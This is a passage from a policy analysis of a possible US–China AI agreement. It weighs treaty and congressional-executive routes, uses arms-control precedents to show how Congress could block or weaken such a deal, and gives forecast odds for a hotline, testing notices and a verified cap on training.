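It is a close question whether this would limit "armaments". Chips are not weapons, and most AI models are used for civilian work. But the cap would also apply to models that the armed forces use, and the 1961 law covers limits on the forces as well as their arms. A President who had told the public that superintelligence was as dangerous as nuclear weapons would also find it awkward to tell Congress that limiting it was unrelated to arms.

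Congress would have to pass laws to carry out the agreement whether or not the Senate had to approve it as a treaty. No existing law clearly lets a President stop an American company from training a large model in the United States. A cap would need criminal or civil penalties, money for monitoring and a legal basis for letting inspectors in. Companies that had to move their chips into monitored buildings might demand compensation. The limits on research would probably also face a First Amendment challenge, since publishing a scientific result is a form of speech.

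A congressional-executive agreement therefore fits best, because one law could both approve it and bind the companies. The main risk is that some senators who liked the agreement might vote against the law because it bypassed the Senate's treaty power.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best guide to how long inspections under an AI agreement would take to begin, because it also sent foreign inspectors into private businesses. The United States signed it in January 1993, but inspections of private American plants began only in 2000, after Congress had passed a law and the Commerce Department had issued its rules. That wait of more than seven years is the upper end of the range. At the lower end, the quickest major arms treaties entered into force within about a year of signing, but writing the rules and installing the monitoring equipment would probably add at least another year, even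 if Congress passed the law at once.

A frightening accident could shorten both the negotiations and the wait between signing and entry into force. The Limited Test Ban Treaty was signed less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis and entered into force 66 days later. But a crisis cannot speed up the engineering needed for verification in the same way, so the two sides might have to rely on cruder checks at first, such as switching off whole data centers.

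The convention also shows how a law that carries out an agreement can weaken it. Congress allowed the President to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate had already insisted that no chemical samples leave the United States for analysis. Other countries could cite those exceptions when they wanted their own. If Congress let the President turn inspectors away from a data center that did military work, China would surely claim the same right, and inspectors might be unable to check the most important data centers.

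Changing the cap later could be just as hard. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, so a fixed cap would become less strict every year. If the agreement itself set the cap, each reduction might need another Senate vote. The extended deadline for START II needed one and never got it. New START had a joint commission that could adjust technical details without going back to the Senate. An AI agreement could let a commission lower the cap, but that would be more than a technical adjustment, and many legislators would object to foreign officials having a say in what American companies may build.

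### How Congress could stop a deal it never votes on

A President who made the hotline or testing agreement alone would still depend on Congress for money and legal powers. The two would most likely fight over technology exports. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy with a license was Nvidia's H200, which the company ranks below its best chips. That week the Commerce Department had also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centers abroad.

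These limits are largely up to the executive branch, so a President could offer to relax them in return for Chinese promises on AI. Congress could remove that option by writing the limits into law. In December 2025 Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill to let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can review arms sales.

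The President could veto a standalone bill like that one, and 34 senators could sustain the veto. A provision in the annual defense bill would be a stronger threat.

Henry Jackson, the senator whose amendment slowed the SALT I Interim Agreement, used trade law in this way. In October 1972 the Nixon administration signed a trade agreement with the Soviet Union that depended on Congress lowering tariffs on Soviet goods. Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik amended a trade bill so that the Soviet Union would get the lower tariffs only if it let its citizens emigrate freely. President Ford signed the bill on January 3, 1975. Eleven days later, Secretary of State Kissinger announced that Moscow would not bring the agreement into force.

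Congress can also refuse to fund the talks. In 2011 it barred the White House science office from spending money on joint activities with China. The office still took part in talks with Chinese officials on innovation policy, because the Justice Department considered the ban unconstitutional when it interfered with diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks.

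That dispute did not stop the talks, and a similar ban might not stop a President from using a hotline. Such a ban would do more damage to a testing agreement, which needs technical staff and equipment for years. The agency employing those staff might not want to break a spending law every time they met their Chinese counterparts, even with a Justice Department opinion to rely on.

Late or inadequate funding from Congress can weaken an agreement. In a 1994 deal that did not go to the Senate, the Clinton administration promised North Korea shipments of fuel oil in return for a freeze on its nuclear program. Congress disliked the deal and often provided less money than the shipments cost. Deliveries ran late, and North Korea complained that Washington was not keeping its word. The late oil was not the main reason the deal collapsed, since North Korea was also secretly working on another way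 to make bomb material.

Export laws can also help an agreement. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025 would have required exported AI chips to include a way to confirm their location. The bill was meant to stop smuggling, but a cap on training would need the same technology.

### Who wants an agreement, and what kind

Seventeen Democratic senators have asked for a formal agreement with China on AI. That is a quarter of the 67 votes a treaty would need if every senator voted, and half of the 34 that could block one. Their request does not commit them to any particular text, and a formal agreement need not be a treaty. Their support might matter more for a law, since a Republican President who wanted to pass one would need only a few Democrats to reach 60 votes.

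Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, has called for a comprehensive treaty. A single treaty could cover the hotline, the testing and the cap, which would make it harder for China to accept the easy parts and ignore the rest. It would also show that support extended beyond one President. But the hotline would have to wait for the cap. In 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev avoided a similar problem by signing two agreements in different legal forms at one summit. The US and China could similarly start the hotline at once and leave the cap for a later agreement.

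Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks a deal is very unlikely under present conditions. One reason to agree is that China's leaders still think they can win the AI race, whereas Gorbachev no longer thought he could win the arms race when he signed the INF Treaty. The Trump administration does not want to slow down either. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Bessent has called that lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

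This is a strong reason not to expect a cap soon, but a much weaker reason to doubt smaller agreements, since the two governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel while both were racing. Some Chinese scholars similarly consider a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommend narrow projects, such as technical exchanges on testing and joint exercises for AI emergencies.

The R Street Institute, a free-market research group in Washington, advises the United States to sign nothing. The strongest argument for this is that a promise would restrain the United States more than China. American companies, courts and journalists would expose an American violation, while a Chinese one could stay hidden for years. Even a vague principle might give American critics a standard to hold the Pentagon to without creating equivalent pressure in Beijing.

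That concern is reasonable for a cap without inspections. It is much weaker for a hotline, which costs little and which either side can stop using. For notices of training runs, the strength of the concern depends on the details, because the United States would reveal plans that China might not otherwise learn about, and it could not easily check China's notices in return. A trial period with very brief notices would limit the loss if China reported nothing useful.

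The Senate is not the main obstacle in any of these arguments. McGuire's argument is about whether China and the United States want a deal, and the case for signing nothing is about whether a deal would be worth having. If both governments came to want a cap, getting 67 Senate votes would become a serious problem, but many senators would probably have changed their minds too.

### "Announced", "signed", "in force" and "being carried out"

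One change of wording can turn a forecast about a US–China AI agreement from near certain to almost impossible. The table gives rough chances that each agreement will meet each description by the end of 2027. These estimates are judgments based on the cases above, and someone else could reasonably halve or double many of them.

| Wording | Hotline and principle | Testing standards and notice | Verified cap |
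|---|---|---|---|
| *Announced*: both governments say they have agreed | Already true of the channel | 25% | 3% |
| *Signed*: officials sign a shared text | 45% | 10% | 1% |
| *In force*: a binding agreement has taken legal effect | 15% | 3% | Under 1% |
| *Being carried out*: both sides are doing what they promised | 65% | 10% | Under 1% |

The probability for testing and notice is low because the governments would have to agree to both, and neither has publicly proposed notices of training runs. The probability that they exchange testing methods, with or without notices, should be well above 50 percent, since Bessent has already said he expects it.

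The chances do not fall steadily from the top row to the bottom, because a political commitment has no legal effect and so can never be "in force", however well both sides keep it. The incident channel could be working every day in 2027 and still count as a failure in a forecast of whether it would be "in force". An agreement can also be in force before it is fully carried out. The Chemical Weapons Convention was in force for the United States for three years before inspectors could enter private American plants.

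Whether an agreement is signed is a poor test of its importance. The US and Chinese militaries may soon sign their memorandum on crisis communication, but such memorandums are often nonbinding. Bush and Gorbachev announced the 1991 withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons in speeches, without signing an agreement.

People can disagree even about whether an agreement has been "announced". In September the White House said the two countries had "established" the AI dialogue, while Beijing said they had agreed to establish it. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions counts as announced if Bessent's word is enough, but not if both governments have to confirm it. A forecaster can avoid most of these disputes by naming the documents that would settle the question, such as matching statements from the White House and China's Foreign Ministry.

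"Being carried out" is closest to what most people want to know, but it is the hardest to check. Outsiders could see a public test of the hotline, but they might never learn about a real warning, because both governments would have reasons to keep it quiet. They would have to rely on inspectors to know whether a cap on training was being followed. Without inspectors, either country could break the cap for years while forecasters recorded the agreement as a success.
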